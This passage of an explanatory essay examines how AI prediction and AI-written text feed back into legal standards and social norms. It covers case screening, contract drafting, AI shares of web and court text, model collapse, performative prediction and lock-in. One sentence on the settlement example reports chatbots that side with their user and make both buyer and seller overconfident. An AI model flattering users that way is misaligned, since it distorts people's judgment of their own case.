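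Even a correct prediction can have this effect. If the claim has a 10 percent chance of success, about one in ten such cases would succeed, assuming they are independent, and one victory could establish a right for thousands of people. The lawyer collects a fee only from the client, not from the others who benefit, so turning the client away may be sensible for the lawyer even though it leaves courts less informed.

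Research from before these tools became common supports the first part of this argument. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander, Camille Gear Rich and Zev Eigen studied lawyers who represented employees. The lawyers thought discrimination claims were hard to win, so they moved toward claims for unpaid wages, which were easier to prove. As a result, some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. These lawyers relied on their own experience, and two of them could disagree about a client. If they all used the same software, a client whom one lawyer rejected would have less reason to try another.

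Alexander also sees reasons for hope. A lawyer who can accurately identify safe cases can use the income from them to pay for risky ones. Software might also reveal neglected kinds of claim. She describes Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in Florida who discovered by accident that some clients were owed overtime pay. His firm became one of the busiest in the country for wage claims. Better data could help more lawyers make such discoveries without relying on chance.

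Wage claims support both sides of Alexander's argument, because they gave many workers a lawyer for the first time but also drew lawyers away from workers who had suffered discrimination. She treats the overall effect of prediction as an open question. The effect probably depends on who uses the software. Lawyers who want to change the law may take a case because no court has decided the point.

### Writing contracts and arguments to fit a prediction

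Even if lawyers turn no clients away, the range of arguments made in court can shrink because lawyers may drop the most original ones. In *High Tech, Low Fidelity* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Laurence Diver and Pauline McBride argue that this subtle change is a greater risk than complete reliance on AI. Search software ranks some cases above others, and drafting software suggests some arguments and omits others. Lawyers use what they see, so the highly ranked cases and suggested arguments appear in more court documents. Later searches may then rank them even higher because lawyers have used them so often, whether or not they are the most relevant.

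Companies can adapt even earlier, when they write a contract. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) reports that people increasingly use language models to draft, interpret and challenge insurance policies. Lawyers have also begun to advise customers about this, for instance in Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*.

Before selling a policy, an insurer might ask a chatbot what the word "landscaping" includes. If the answer is that it can include trampolines, the insurer might add a sentence excluding them, and other insurers might do the same. After that, a policy without the sentence probably does cover trampolines, because an insurer that wanted to exclude them would have said so. Even if the chatbot's reading was doubtful at first, it becomes correct as drafters respond to it. Gibson's doctrinal feedback works in a similar way, except that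 doctors are the ones responding.

In this example the customer gains a clearer contract. Customers are worse off if the chatbot interprets a word more narrowly than most of them do. The insurer then has no reason to explain the word, and customers discover the narrow meaning only when they make a claim. Under the rule that Colorado Lawyer describes, courts should ask what a person of ordinary intelligence would understand, and should resolve any ambiguity in the customer's favor. That second protection works only if the court notices the ambiguity. In the Duke survey, models often agreed with each other more than people did. A judge who tests a word on a chatbot could therefore think its meaning is clear when the public disagrees about it. Newsom considers some variation between a model's answers useful, since ordinary people vary in how they speak, but one model's varied answers can't replace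 a survey of the public.

Software for following the law can also shift practice in a consistent direction. Crootof describes law professor Susan Morse's argument that the direction depends on who is likely to challenge the software's mistakes. The authorities are likely to challenge a commercial tax program that lets customers pay too little, so its developer has a reason to be overcautious. A government program that decides on welfare benefits is more likely to be challenged when it is too strict, so its designers have a reason to be lenient. One-sided departures like these could start the drift Gibson describes.

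Predictable rulings make it easier for people to plan. Weber (2020) considers the extreme case in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* The "legal singularity" is a hypothetical point at which software can predict with certainty how the law applies to everyone. Weber accepts that this would make the legal system more efficient, but argues that predictability is also meant to prevent arbitrary government. For that, people need to understand the reasons for a rule and be able to challenge it, because even a perfectly predictable rule could be one that nobody can justify.

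### Cheaper lawsuits and faster legal change

The economist Henry Thompson expects AI to speed up legal change in some areas, although everything so far suggests that it would slow the law down. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI makes lawsuits cheaper, which brings more disputes to trial and gives courts more opportunities to change precedent.

He identifies two effects that work against each other. The contracting effect is that fewer disputes arise if lawyers can cheaply write contracts that cover more of what might go wrong. The litigation effect is that cheaper trials give people less reason to write a detailed contract or to settle. Both effects operate in contract and property law, so the result there is uncertain. Tort law, which includes negligence, often deals with strangers who had no contract, and in those cases only the litigation effect applies. Reasonable care could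 therefore become one of the fastest-changing standards.

Thompson illustrates the choice between settlement and trial with a dispute over a used van that breaks down. The buyer will accept no less than the expected award minus the cost of a trial. The seller will pay no more than the expected award plus the cost of a trial. Cheaper trials raise the buyer's minimum and lower the seller's maximum. The table adds figures to the example, with $10,000 at stake.

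| Cost of trial for each side | Buyer's chance of winning, as each side sees it | Least the buyer accepts | Most the seller pays | Room to settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Buyer 70%, seller 30% | $4,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| $1,500 | Buyer 70%, seller 30% | $5,500 | $4,500 | No |
| $1,500 | Both 50% | $3,500 | $6,500 | Yes |

Halving the cost leads to a trial in the second row, as Thompson predicts. But the third row shows that this happens only because the two sides disagree about the buyer's chances. If they agree, they always have some room to settle as long as a trial costs anything.

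The effect of AI therefore depends on the estimate each side gets from it. A forecasting tool that gives both the same estimate would encourage settlement and leave courts fewer cases to decide. The American Arbitration Association already has a "Resolution Simulator" that gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision, according to BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution*. A chatbot that sides with its user, like those Cheng and colleagues tested, could make both the buyer and the seller overconfident and lead more of them to go to trial.

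There is good evidence that AI makes legal work cheaper. Thompson cites experiments in which it sped up legal tasks by 12 to 32 percent and raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 percent. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey covering 27 countries, 40 percent of lawyers worked in offices that used AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. These figures concern speed and adoption, and do not show that people are filing more lawsuits, the next step in Thompson's theory.

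More lawsuits would not necessarily mean more new arguments. If courts decide 1,000 negligence claims a year and 5 percent raise a new question, they have 50 chances to develop the law. If AI doubles the number of claims but prediction software reduces the share that raise a new question to 2 percent, only 40 chances remain. Thompson's argument concerns the number of claims and Alexander's concerns the share that raise new questions, so both could be right and courts could still end up with either more or fewer chances to develop the law. To find out which, researchers would have to count new legal questions as well as filings, and compare areas where lawyers use AI heavily with those where they don't.

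AI could increase the number of new claims overall if people without lawyers use it to bring them. Alexander cites a 2017 study which found that low-income American households received inadequate or no legal help for 86 percent of their civil legal problems. If every lawyer had refused the case, someone in Emily B.'s position might now use a chatbot to prepare it alone. That would bypass the screening that Alexander fears, but court procedures are difficult for people without training, and a judge may never reach the central argument.

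Thompson notes that courts might also respond to the extra work by raising filing fees or tightening the rules on who may sue, which would remove some of the disputes that could have changed the law. Higher fees would be hardest on people with little money, including many whom AI had just helped to file. An overloaded court might instead use AI to decide routine claims faster. More cases would then reach a decision, but each would be more likely to receive the answer the system had learned from earlier cases.

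## How AI judgments return as training data

When a court uses AI to help decide refund claims, developers may train later models on its written decisions. A model's judgment can reach a later model through web pages, legal documents, the writing of people who have adopted its view, and ratings that one model gives to another's answers. Researchers have good figures for web pages and some for legal documents. But most of these figures measure how much text AI wrote or edited, and are little help in determining whose judgment the text contains.

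### AI-written text on the web

The web is the largest source of training text for language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much of the web AI has written. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of the web that supplies much of the text developers train on. The pages date from January 2019 to August 2026 and cover every language. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when the web had almost no AI text.

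By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33 percent among pages only in English and 17 percent among pages with no English.

AI text is also most common on the sites that show how things are ordinarily done. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the highest-ranked group. On US government sites the share was 5.8 percent. A model that learns about refund periods from small shops' websites is therefore trained on pages from the group where AI text is most common, while official statements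 of the rules are still mostly written by people.

These figures describe all pages online at a given time. The marketing firm Graphite, whose work Visokay and colleagues cite, looked only at newly published English articles and found that the AI share stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true because the AI share of all pages keeps rising until it catches up with the AI share of new pages.

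Neither measure shows how much AI text a later model learns from, since developers filter pages and give some more weight than others. They also don't show who decided what a page would say. One shop owner may choose a six-week refund period and ask a chatbot only to correct the grammar, while another lets the chatbot choose the period. Both pages count as AI text, but only the second passes on a model's judgment about the refund period.

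### Court filings, opinions and legal scholarship

Legal documents make up far less text than the web, but they discuss standards directly. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly selected 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from US federal civil cases in each year from 2019 to 2026, and checked them with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The share flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms explain little of this rise. The true share may be higher, because the archive they used has too few complaints from people without lawyers.

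People without lawyers are bringing more cases. Their share of federal civil cases was about 11 percent for two decades and reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. This fits the suggestion that AI lets people bring claims without a lawyer, though the timing alone can't prove that AI caused the increase.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers on three features of writing style. The complaints that scored as AI-written cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61 percent versus 54 percent) and ended more of them early. A complaint that fails early still adds text to the archives, but it gives a judge little reason to write about the standard, so it could influence a later model without affecting the law.

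The legal scholar Julian Nyarko ran Pangram on articles in top US law reviews, and Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write* (2026) quotes the results. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran it on ten series of US and Chinese government-related documents. They found no sign of AI writing in a sample of documents about AI from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. On average, Pangram flagged 13 percent of each document from China's internet regulator, one of the highest scores among the Chinese sources. The table compares the latest estimates, which use different units.

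| Text | Period | AI share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% | Pages with any AI-written or AI-edited text |
| Federal civil complaints (Shah and Levy) | Early 2026 | 18% | Complaints that the detector flags |
| Complaints by people without lawyers, not on a court form (Cohen-Sasson) | After ChatGPT's release, to 2025 | 13.9% | Flagged complaints beyond the rate before ChatGPT |
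| Top law reviews (Leiter Reports) | 2026 | 15.2% | Articles with any AI text |
| Top law reviews (Leiter Reports) | 2026 | 1.1% | Words |
| US government documents (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Early 2026 | 5% | Average share of a document's text |

The two rows for law reviews differ because one counts articles and the other counts words. AI text appeared in 25 of 165 articles, but most of those contained only a little, so its share of words was far smaller than its share of articles. Because a model learns from words, counting documents can greatly exaggerate how much AI text it trains on.

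Judicial opinions affect legal standards more than any of these documents do, but there is less evidence about them. LawNext reports that only 1.8 percent of judges in the Northwestern survey, or about two people, said they used AI to draft documents they file, such as orders and opinions. But judges may not know about all of their staff's AI use. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that two judges released opinions containing fake information, which they later traced to their staff's use of AI. By December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig was writing about a rise in AI-written opinions, in *Against AI-Shaming v2*.

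Courts also catch some AI text before it can influence a ruling. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a brief without checking it, and ordered her to pay $2,500. The brief included claims that the cases it cited did not support. Both the brief and the ruling that rejects it remain in the court's records, so a later model may learn the error or the correction, depending on which documents its developer collects.

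### Influence that leaves no machine text

Someone who learns from a chatbot that four weeks is a normal refund period may later write the same thing in a review or a contract without using AI. An AI-text detector would correctly classify that text as human-written. Researchers have measured this kind of influence mainly in vocabulary, such as the spread in speech of words ChatGPT uses unusually often.

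Even for vocabulary, it is hard to tell AI editing from people imitating AI's wording. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates from changes in word use that AI had helped write or edit almost 90 percent of papers in a large biomedical archive by the end of 2025. Some of the change could come from scientists who have picked up the words themselves, though the researchers think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing. There is no comparable estimate of how many people have adopted a model's judgment about what is reasonable.

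Ratings can carry a judgment from one model to another without any published text. The raters in post-training can be models, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022. If the rating model judges four weeks reasonable, it may give higher scores to answers that call it reasonable, and the new model will learn to produce them. This could happen even if no shop or customer ever followed the first model's advice.

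Scans of the web cannot measure this route, because developers keep the ratings in their own files. Xie and Alanwar cite research on alignment, the training that fits a model to its developers' aims. In that research, alignment reduced the variety of concepts in models' answers, and no model matched the variety of a human population. But alignment can also use human ratings, so the research does not show how much of the reduction comes from models rating models.

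### How a minority view disappears

Repeated training on AI text can remove rare views even if no model is biased against them. Imagine 20 texts about refunds. One of them, or 5 percent, says that buyers should have six months. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 20 new texts, each with a 5 percent chance of giving the minority view. The next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the view is

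0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Once the view disappears from one model's texts, no later model can learn it from its predecessor. If it survives, it can still disappear in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is 52 percent after two rounds and 61 percent after three, and it rises to 95 percent if the process continues indefinitely. In the other 5 percent of cases, the view becomes more common by luck until it replaces the majority view.

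Developers use far more than 20 texts. With 2,000, chance alone would typically take hundreds of rounds to remove a view that starts at 5 percent. But a model that favors the most common answer can remove it much faster. Suppose each model squares the odds it learns. The odds against the minority view start at 19 to 1, rise to 361 to 1 after one round and exceed 130,000 to 1 after two. Models' tendency to cluster on one answer may therefore threaten minority views more than random loss does.

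Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier ones lose rare content. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) cites another 2024 study, where Guo and colleagues found that vocabulary, grammar and meaning all became less varied over repeated rounds of training. Chang, who studies the minority language Hakka in Taiwan, adds that nobody has yet established whether a loss of variety in models makes communities' use of language less varied too.

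### Adding AI text to human text instead of replacing it

In the example, each model's texts replace the earlier ones. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models can avoid collapse if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic data to it.

In the refund example, if developers keep the original 20 texts and add 20 more each round, the text that favors six months never leaves the collection. After nine rounds it is one of 200 texts, so the minority view still makes up 0.5 percent of the collection even if no model has repeated it. Each new batch also matters less than the one before, since the first makes up half of the collection when it is added and the ninth only a tenth.

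Later work has tested less favorable conditions. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that replacing human data with synthetic data leads to collapse, while adding synthetic data to it does not. When they trained each new model on a fixed-size sample from the growing collection, which is closer to what a developer with a limited budget would do, the models got worse, but slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, proves in a simplified mathematical setting that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts or reproduces its original data, so a model could do well in them and still lose a view that few people hold.

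Common Crawl keeps its old scans of the web, so developers can train on all of them or only the latest. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that a training set drawn equally from all 71 scans since 2019 would have AI text on roughly 6 or 7 percent of its pages. With only the latest scan, the share would be 24 percent.

Keeping old text in the training data protects minority views, but it also adds to democratic lag because the text records old norms. A developer who trained only on text from before ChatGPT would avoid nearly all AI influence but miss how people's expectations have changed since 2022.

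### Why filtering cannot restore a norm

If AI-written pages give the wrong date for a battle, a developer can remove those pages, and historical records still show the right date. A norm, however, depends on what people do and think. Once people have followed a model's answer about a norm, the text they write themselves also supports that answer.

Suppose 50 of 100 shops allow four weeks for refunds and 50 allow six. A chatbot tells owners that four weeks is normal, and 20 of the six-week shops switch. Ten of them paste in the chatbot's wording, and ten write the new terms in their own words. Now 70 shops allow four weeks. A developer with a perfect detector removes the ten AI-written pages. Of the remaining 90 pages, 60 (67 percent) give four weeks. The chatbot raised the share by 20 percentage points, and filtering reversed only about 3 of them.

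Removing every page that the chatbot influenced would not solve the problem either. The 20 shops do allow four weeks now, so their pages are accurate, and a model trained without them would misreport current practice. To find the chatbot's influence, researchers would need to know what the shops would have done without it, and they can't learn that from the text alone.

Filtering out AI text may also exclude some groups more than others. Because AI text is most common on little-known sites, a strict filter would remove more pages from small businesses than from large institutions. In court records, it would remove many complaints from people suing for the first time without a lawyer, since Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints more often came from such people. Some of these litigants probably used AI to express views that were entirely their own.

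Liapis and Panagopoulos use "provenance laundering" to describe how AI-generated wording loses its visible source when people adopt it. Readers then judge it as the writer's own view. Rules requiring labels on AI-written documents do little about this, because the wording can outlast the document in which it first appeared. A judge who reads the same definition in ten briefs may take it for the independent opinion of ten lawyers, when all ten learned it from the same model.

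### When machine wording becomes normal usage

In *Technohybridism*, a theoretical paper that collects no new data, Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that AI-generated text changes norms only if people or institutions select its wording, use it repeatedly and keep it in circulation. The result must also differ from what would have happened without AI. By this standard, finding that 24 percent of web text is AI-generated is not enough to show that norms are already changing.

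For example, a chatbot might propose that an insurer define landscaping to include trampolines. If the insurer's lawyers reject the definition, or use it in one letter and forget it, nothing changes. If they put it in a standard policy sold for ten years, it can affect what customers and courts expect. But if the lawyers would have written the same definition anyway, AI has only helped to preserve existing usage. The wording would be the same in either case, so researchers would have to compare it with an estimate of what insurers would have written without AI.

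Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that wording has become a norm, which takes more than everyone using it. People correct those who depart from it, they expect others to use it, and institutions write it into templates, guidelines or similar documents. In the insurance example, a senior lawyer might restore the standard definition when a junior colleague changes it, and other insurers might ask why a policy lacks it. This can all happen without anyone knowing that the wording came from a chatbot.

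Institutions that write templates have far more influence than people who use an AI phrase once. Companies that develop models also have an unusual kind of influence, because people cannot adopt wording from a model that never suggests it. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that even a small amount of adoption can build up if it continues long enough.

Their argument that generation is not enough applies better to communities than to models. A website that nobody reads will not change what customers expect, but Common Crawl may still copy it, and a developer may train on it. The next model could then be more confident than the last that four weeks is normal, while the community's view stays the same. The loop would have made the model less accurate without changing the norm.

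Liapis and Panagopoulos also rank the evidence by how deep a change it shows. The evidence is strongest for changes in individual words. Evidence of changes in how people frame and argue about an issue comes only from experiments, most of which cover a single session. There is no evidence yet of changes in the distinctions people draw or the conclusions they consider justified. A change in what people mean by "reasonable" would belong to the last group.

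Adoption can also reverse. "Delve" became less common in scientific abstracts after publicity about how often ChatGPT used it, apparently because researchers had begun to avoid it or edit it out. People can do this with a word they recognize as typical of AI, but they can't tell from a four-week refund period whether a chatbot or a shopkeeper chose it.

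## Mathematical models of the loop and a test on real conversations

A chatbot's effect on one judge, one shop or one training set may be small. Whether such effects fade or build up over the years depends on how the steps of the loop combine, which researchers have begun to study with mathematical models. The models' results follow from assumptions about trust, retraining and whose views the AI learns from. Those assumptions have to be tested against data, and the main attempt to find the loop in real conversations produced mixed results.

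### A norm that would change without AI

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a norm would move 1 point a year if nobody consulted AI. A point could be one extra day for returning a product. Each year people give a weight of 0.7 to the norm they would have reached on their own and 0.3 to a model's reading of the norm:

next norm = 0.7 × (norm + 1) + 0.3 × reading.

Suppose developers never retrain the model, so its reading stays at the norm from the time of its snapshot, which counts here as 0. The norm reaches 0.70 after one year, 1.19 after two and 1.53 after three. It levels off at 2.33, where the pull of the old reading cancels the yearly change. With a weight of only 0.1 on the reading, the norm would still level off, but at 9 points. An outdated model holds the norm back much as the accident studies held back the speed limit, except that nobody chose the model's reading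 for its safety.

If developers instead retrain the model every year on the current norm, the norm moves 0.7 points a year and never stops. It is slower than it would be without AI because even an accurate reading reports where the norm is, not where it is heading. If the training text is one year old, the speed drops to about 0.54. For text that is a years old, the long-run speed is

0.7 / (1 + 0.3a)

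points a year, or about 0.21 if the text is eight years old. Frequent retraining therefore helps less than it seems to if each new model learns mostly from old text.

A recurring error can also stop the norm from changing. If every new model learns from current text but gives scores that are 2.33 points too low, the error cancels the whole yearly change.

Suppose that community A starts at 0 and community B at 10. If both consult the same model, the gap between them shrinks to 0.7 of its size each year, whatever the model's output, so it is 7 points after one year and 1.7 after five. In the table, a shared model takes the average of the two norms as its input, and a separate model takes only its own community's norm.

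| Norm after 20 years | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 30 |
| One shared model, retrained every year | 19 | 19 |
| Separate models, retrained every year | 14 | 24 |
| One shared model, never retrained | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Separate models, never retrained | 2.3 | 12.3 |

Fresh training data can stop norms from freezing without reducing homogenization. When developers keep a shared model up to date, the norms become homogenized, but both keep rising. Separate outdated models freeze the norms but don't make them more alike.

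The example assumes that people never change how much weight they give the model, although they might well stop trusting one that had become obviously outdated. It also assumes that people have no lasting preferences that pull them back toward their own view.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank considers an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely.

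Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues ask where repeated retraining leads, and distinguish two kinds of good prediction. A stable prediction has the smallest error under the conditions it produces, so retraining would not change it. An optimal prediction has the smallest error when every possible prediction is measured under the conditions that it would produce.

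They illustrate the difference with a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Let μ be the coin's own lean away from 50 percent, and let ε be the fraction of the forecast's lean that the coin picks up. Then

stable lean = μ / (1 − ε) and optimal lean = μ / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a coin would land heads 60 percent of the time without a forecast (μ = 0.1), and a forecast shifts that rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50 percent (ε = 0.2). A forecast of 60 percent raises the true rate to 62 percent. Retraining on the new results gives a forecast of 62 percent, which raises the rate to 62.4, and the process settles at 62.5, where the forecast matches the true rate. But a forecast of 66.7 percent would have a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the coin would land heads only 63.3 percent of the time, because the higher forecast moves the rate further from 50 percent and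 makes each toss easier to predict.

"Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's score. By the same logic, if developers rewarded a model only for matching people's later opinions, it could improve its score by making those opinions more uniform.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable prediction if outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal predictions are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases in which a stable prediction can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

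The underlying question is much older than machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that defeat it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them. Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, but also that they may be useless, because a forecast can agree perfectly with the results while explaining none of the variation in them.

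Suppose, for example, that a model tells shops that half of them allow four weeks for refunds and half allow six. The owners conclude that either is acceptable and choose at random. The report is then accurate, but it doesn't help a customer guess what a particular shop allows. If the model had said that nearly all shops allow six weeks, they might all have done so, making the report both accurate and informative. Since either report could turn out to be accurate, checking it against the facts can't show which one the model should have given.

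An error can become true in the same way. Suppose buyers and sellers consider 35 days reasonable and nothing else is changing, but a model always gives 28. With a weight of 0.3 on the model, the norm falls to 32.9 days after one year and 29.2 after five. The model's error shrinks from 7 days to 1.2, so it would appear far more accurate in a test after five years than in one at the start, even though the model has not changed.

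A default is still a loss to the bank even if the bank helped to cause it, and the bank could lend to some similar applicants at a lower rate to see how many repay. A descriptive standard has no reference point outside the community, so it provides no such warning.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a prediction can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. Drivers who hear of heavy traffic may take another road, and a shop that learns that four weeks is normal may offer six to attract customers. If enough people respond this way, the norm moves away from the model's reading.

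### How a group can mistake its own views for new evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models how a group can become certain of something because an AI keeps repeating the group's own views back to it. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new measurement with some random error. Each person has a private estimate, based only on their own measurements, and an overall estimate that also takes in what the AI said. The AI combines the overall estimates and announces the result to everyone.

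A trust matrix, a table with one row and one column for each agent, records how much each agent relies on each of the others. An entry of 0 means the agent ignores the other's estimate, 1 means it treats that estimate as being as reliable as its own, and a number in between means it discounts the other's confidence. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. All other entries are 0 because people in this model do not talk to each other.

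The mistake is double counting. Someone who thinks the answer is 40 tells the AI, which includes this in its estimate. The person then hears that estimate and takes it as independent support for 40. At the next step, the AI learns that the person has become more confident and passes that confidence back again. Qiu and colleagues think this resembles real use, because developers treat people's preferences as independent of the model and users treat the model as an objective third party.

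To see when this gets out of control, suppose every person gains one unit of confidence. The AI adds up what it receives from N − 1 people and gains (N − 1)λ₁ units. Each person then receives (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units back. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

Below the threshold, recycled confidence fades and the group eventually finds the true number. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add to private confidence at a constant rate, so later evidence counts for less and less. The probability that the group ever settles on the true number is then zero. Qiu and colleagues call this lock-in. In their numerical runs, groups just below the threshold (0.9) found the true number, and groups exactly at the threshold moved toward the true number but became overconfident. Just above the threshold (1.1), all 15 groups settled on a wrong number.

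The threshold looks easy to cross. With 100 people, a trust of only 0.1 in each direction is enough. If trust is 0.2 in each direction, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by four.

But this depends on the AI becoming more confident with every user it learns from. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less, so a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divides one unit of trust equally among its users, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the left side of the threshold equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many people there are. The theorem's practical importance depends largely on how a model's confidence grows with the size of its training data, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure.

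The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. Averaging the first measurements of 100 people typically reduces random error to a tenth of one person's, so a group that locks in its early average might be very nearly right. Lock-in is much more worrying if everyone shares the same error (b in the earlier notation).

Qiu and colleagues list some forces that could prevent lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people. Removing the double counting could also help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models to track where evidence came from, so that they don't count relayed evidence as new. The method reduced amplification in a simulated loop.

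### What a "false belief" means for a legal standard

The theorem applies only when there is a true number that stays the same whatever people believe. A standard such as a reasonable refund period fits that condition imperfectly. Qiu and colleagues apply the idea of lock-in more widely. They warn of false beliefs where objective truth is possible, such as the belief that the sun goes around the earth, and of harmful beliefs where it is not, such as support for slavery.

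One way to apply the theorem is to treat current practice as the true number. People can hold a false belief about how long shops usually allow. But shops may act on that belief, and then the true number moves toward it. The group might end up with a correct belief about a practice that its mistake created, an outcome the theorem does not describe.

The true number can also be read as the view people would reach from their own experience, without hearing from the AI. Lock-in then means that their experience no longer affects the standard. Buyers might find year after year that four weeks is too short, yet each new complaint would carry less weight than the one before, because everyone had already heard so often that four weeks is reasonable. This reading seems more useful for law, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right number of weeks. Researchers would need to test whether the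 standard still responds to new experience, rather than compare it with a correct answer.

### Why faster retraining can make matters worse

In the example at the start, a norm kept moving as long as developers retrained the model on current data. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They add an AI to a standard model of social learning in which people repeatedly replace their view with a weighted average of their contacts' views. The AI also averages people's views and announces the result:

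AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × average view in its training data.

A low ρ means fast updating. Each person then gives some weight to the AI's answer and the rest to their contacts.

Everyone in this model eventually agrees, with or without AI, so it cannot show whether AI causes homogenization. Acemoglu and colleagues use it to study whose starting views determine the final consensus. They define the learning gap as the distance between that consensus and the simple average of everyone's starting views. This average suits a descriptive standard better than Qiu's true number does, because it can represent what the community thought before people influenced each other.

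The learning gap arises because people mostly listen to their own group. A majority three times as large as a minority should have 75 percent of the influence. But if people are four times as likely to be in contact with someone from their own group as with someone from the other, the paper's formulas give the majority about 85 percent. As segregation increases, its share approaches 90 percent.

An AI that updates quickly learns views that already contain this distortion and feeds them back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that below a certain value of ρ, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of communities they consider. Above that value, some choices do. The range includes very segregated communities, such as ones where the majority is three times as large as the minority and contact within a group is more than 60 times as likely as contact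 between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues chose this range to simplify the proof and say it isn't strictly necessary.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues and the opening example disagree about speed because each leaves something out. In the Acemoglu model, people receive all their information at the start and nothing changes afterwards, so a fast AI has nothing new to learn. In the opening example, the norm keeps changing and the AI learns it from undistorted data, so speed can only help. In practice, standards change and training data are distorted, so retraining faster reduces the lag but may strengthen the feedback.

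Changing the training weights is also difficult. In this example, an AI that gives the majority more than 90 percent of the weight always widens the learning gap, and more segregation widens it further. Giving the minority more weight than the majority can help in moderately segregated communities if people rely on the AI only a little. It overcorrects where the groups mix freely and also fails where they hardly mix.

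In this model, people always learn better with a set of local AIs than with no AI. Each local AI specializes in a topic and learns only from the group with direct knowledge of it. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model assumes that people rely most on the AI that specializes in what their own group knows. A general chatbot that answers questions about refunds, consent and dog care is much closer to the global AI.

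### When people keep preferences of their own

In the opening example, two communities became nearly identical within a few years because nothing pulled them back toward their own views. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) includes such a pull in a model of writing style. It represents style as the frequencies of features such as particular words and sentence structures. Each writer has a fixed preferred style, and gives weight λ to the language model's style and 1 − λ to their own preference.

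The authors' styles settle at different points depending on how developers run the model. In the table, λ is 0.5, every author has the same influence on retraining, and two authors' preferences are 10 units apart.

| Model | Where the average style settles | Final gap between the two authors |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, never retrained | Halfway between the authors' preferences and the model's original style | 5 |
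| One shared model, retrained on the authors' writing | The average of the authors' preferences | 5 |
| A personal model for each author, with two-thirds of its new training weight on that author | The average of the authors' preferences | 7.5 |

Retraining a shared model moves the average back to where the authors would have put it but does not change the gap between the authors. Thejaswi and colleagues prove this for the case where all authors have the same λ, for any value below 1. This matches the opening example, where retraining prevented freezing but not homogenization.

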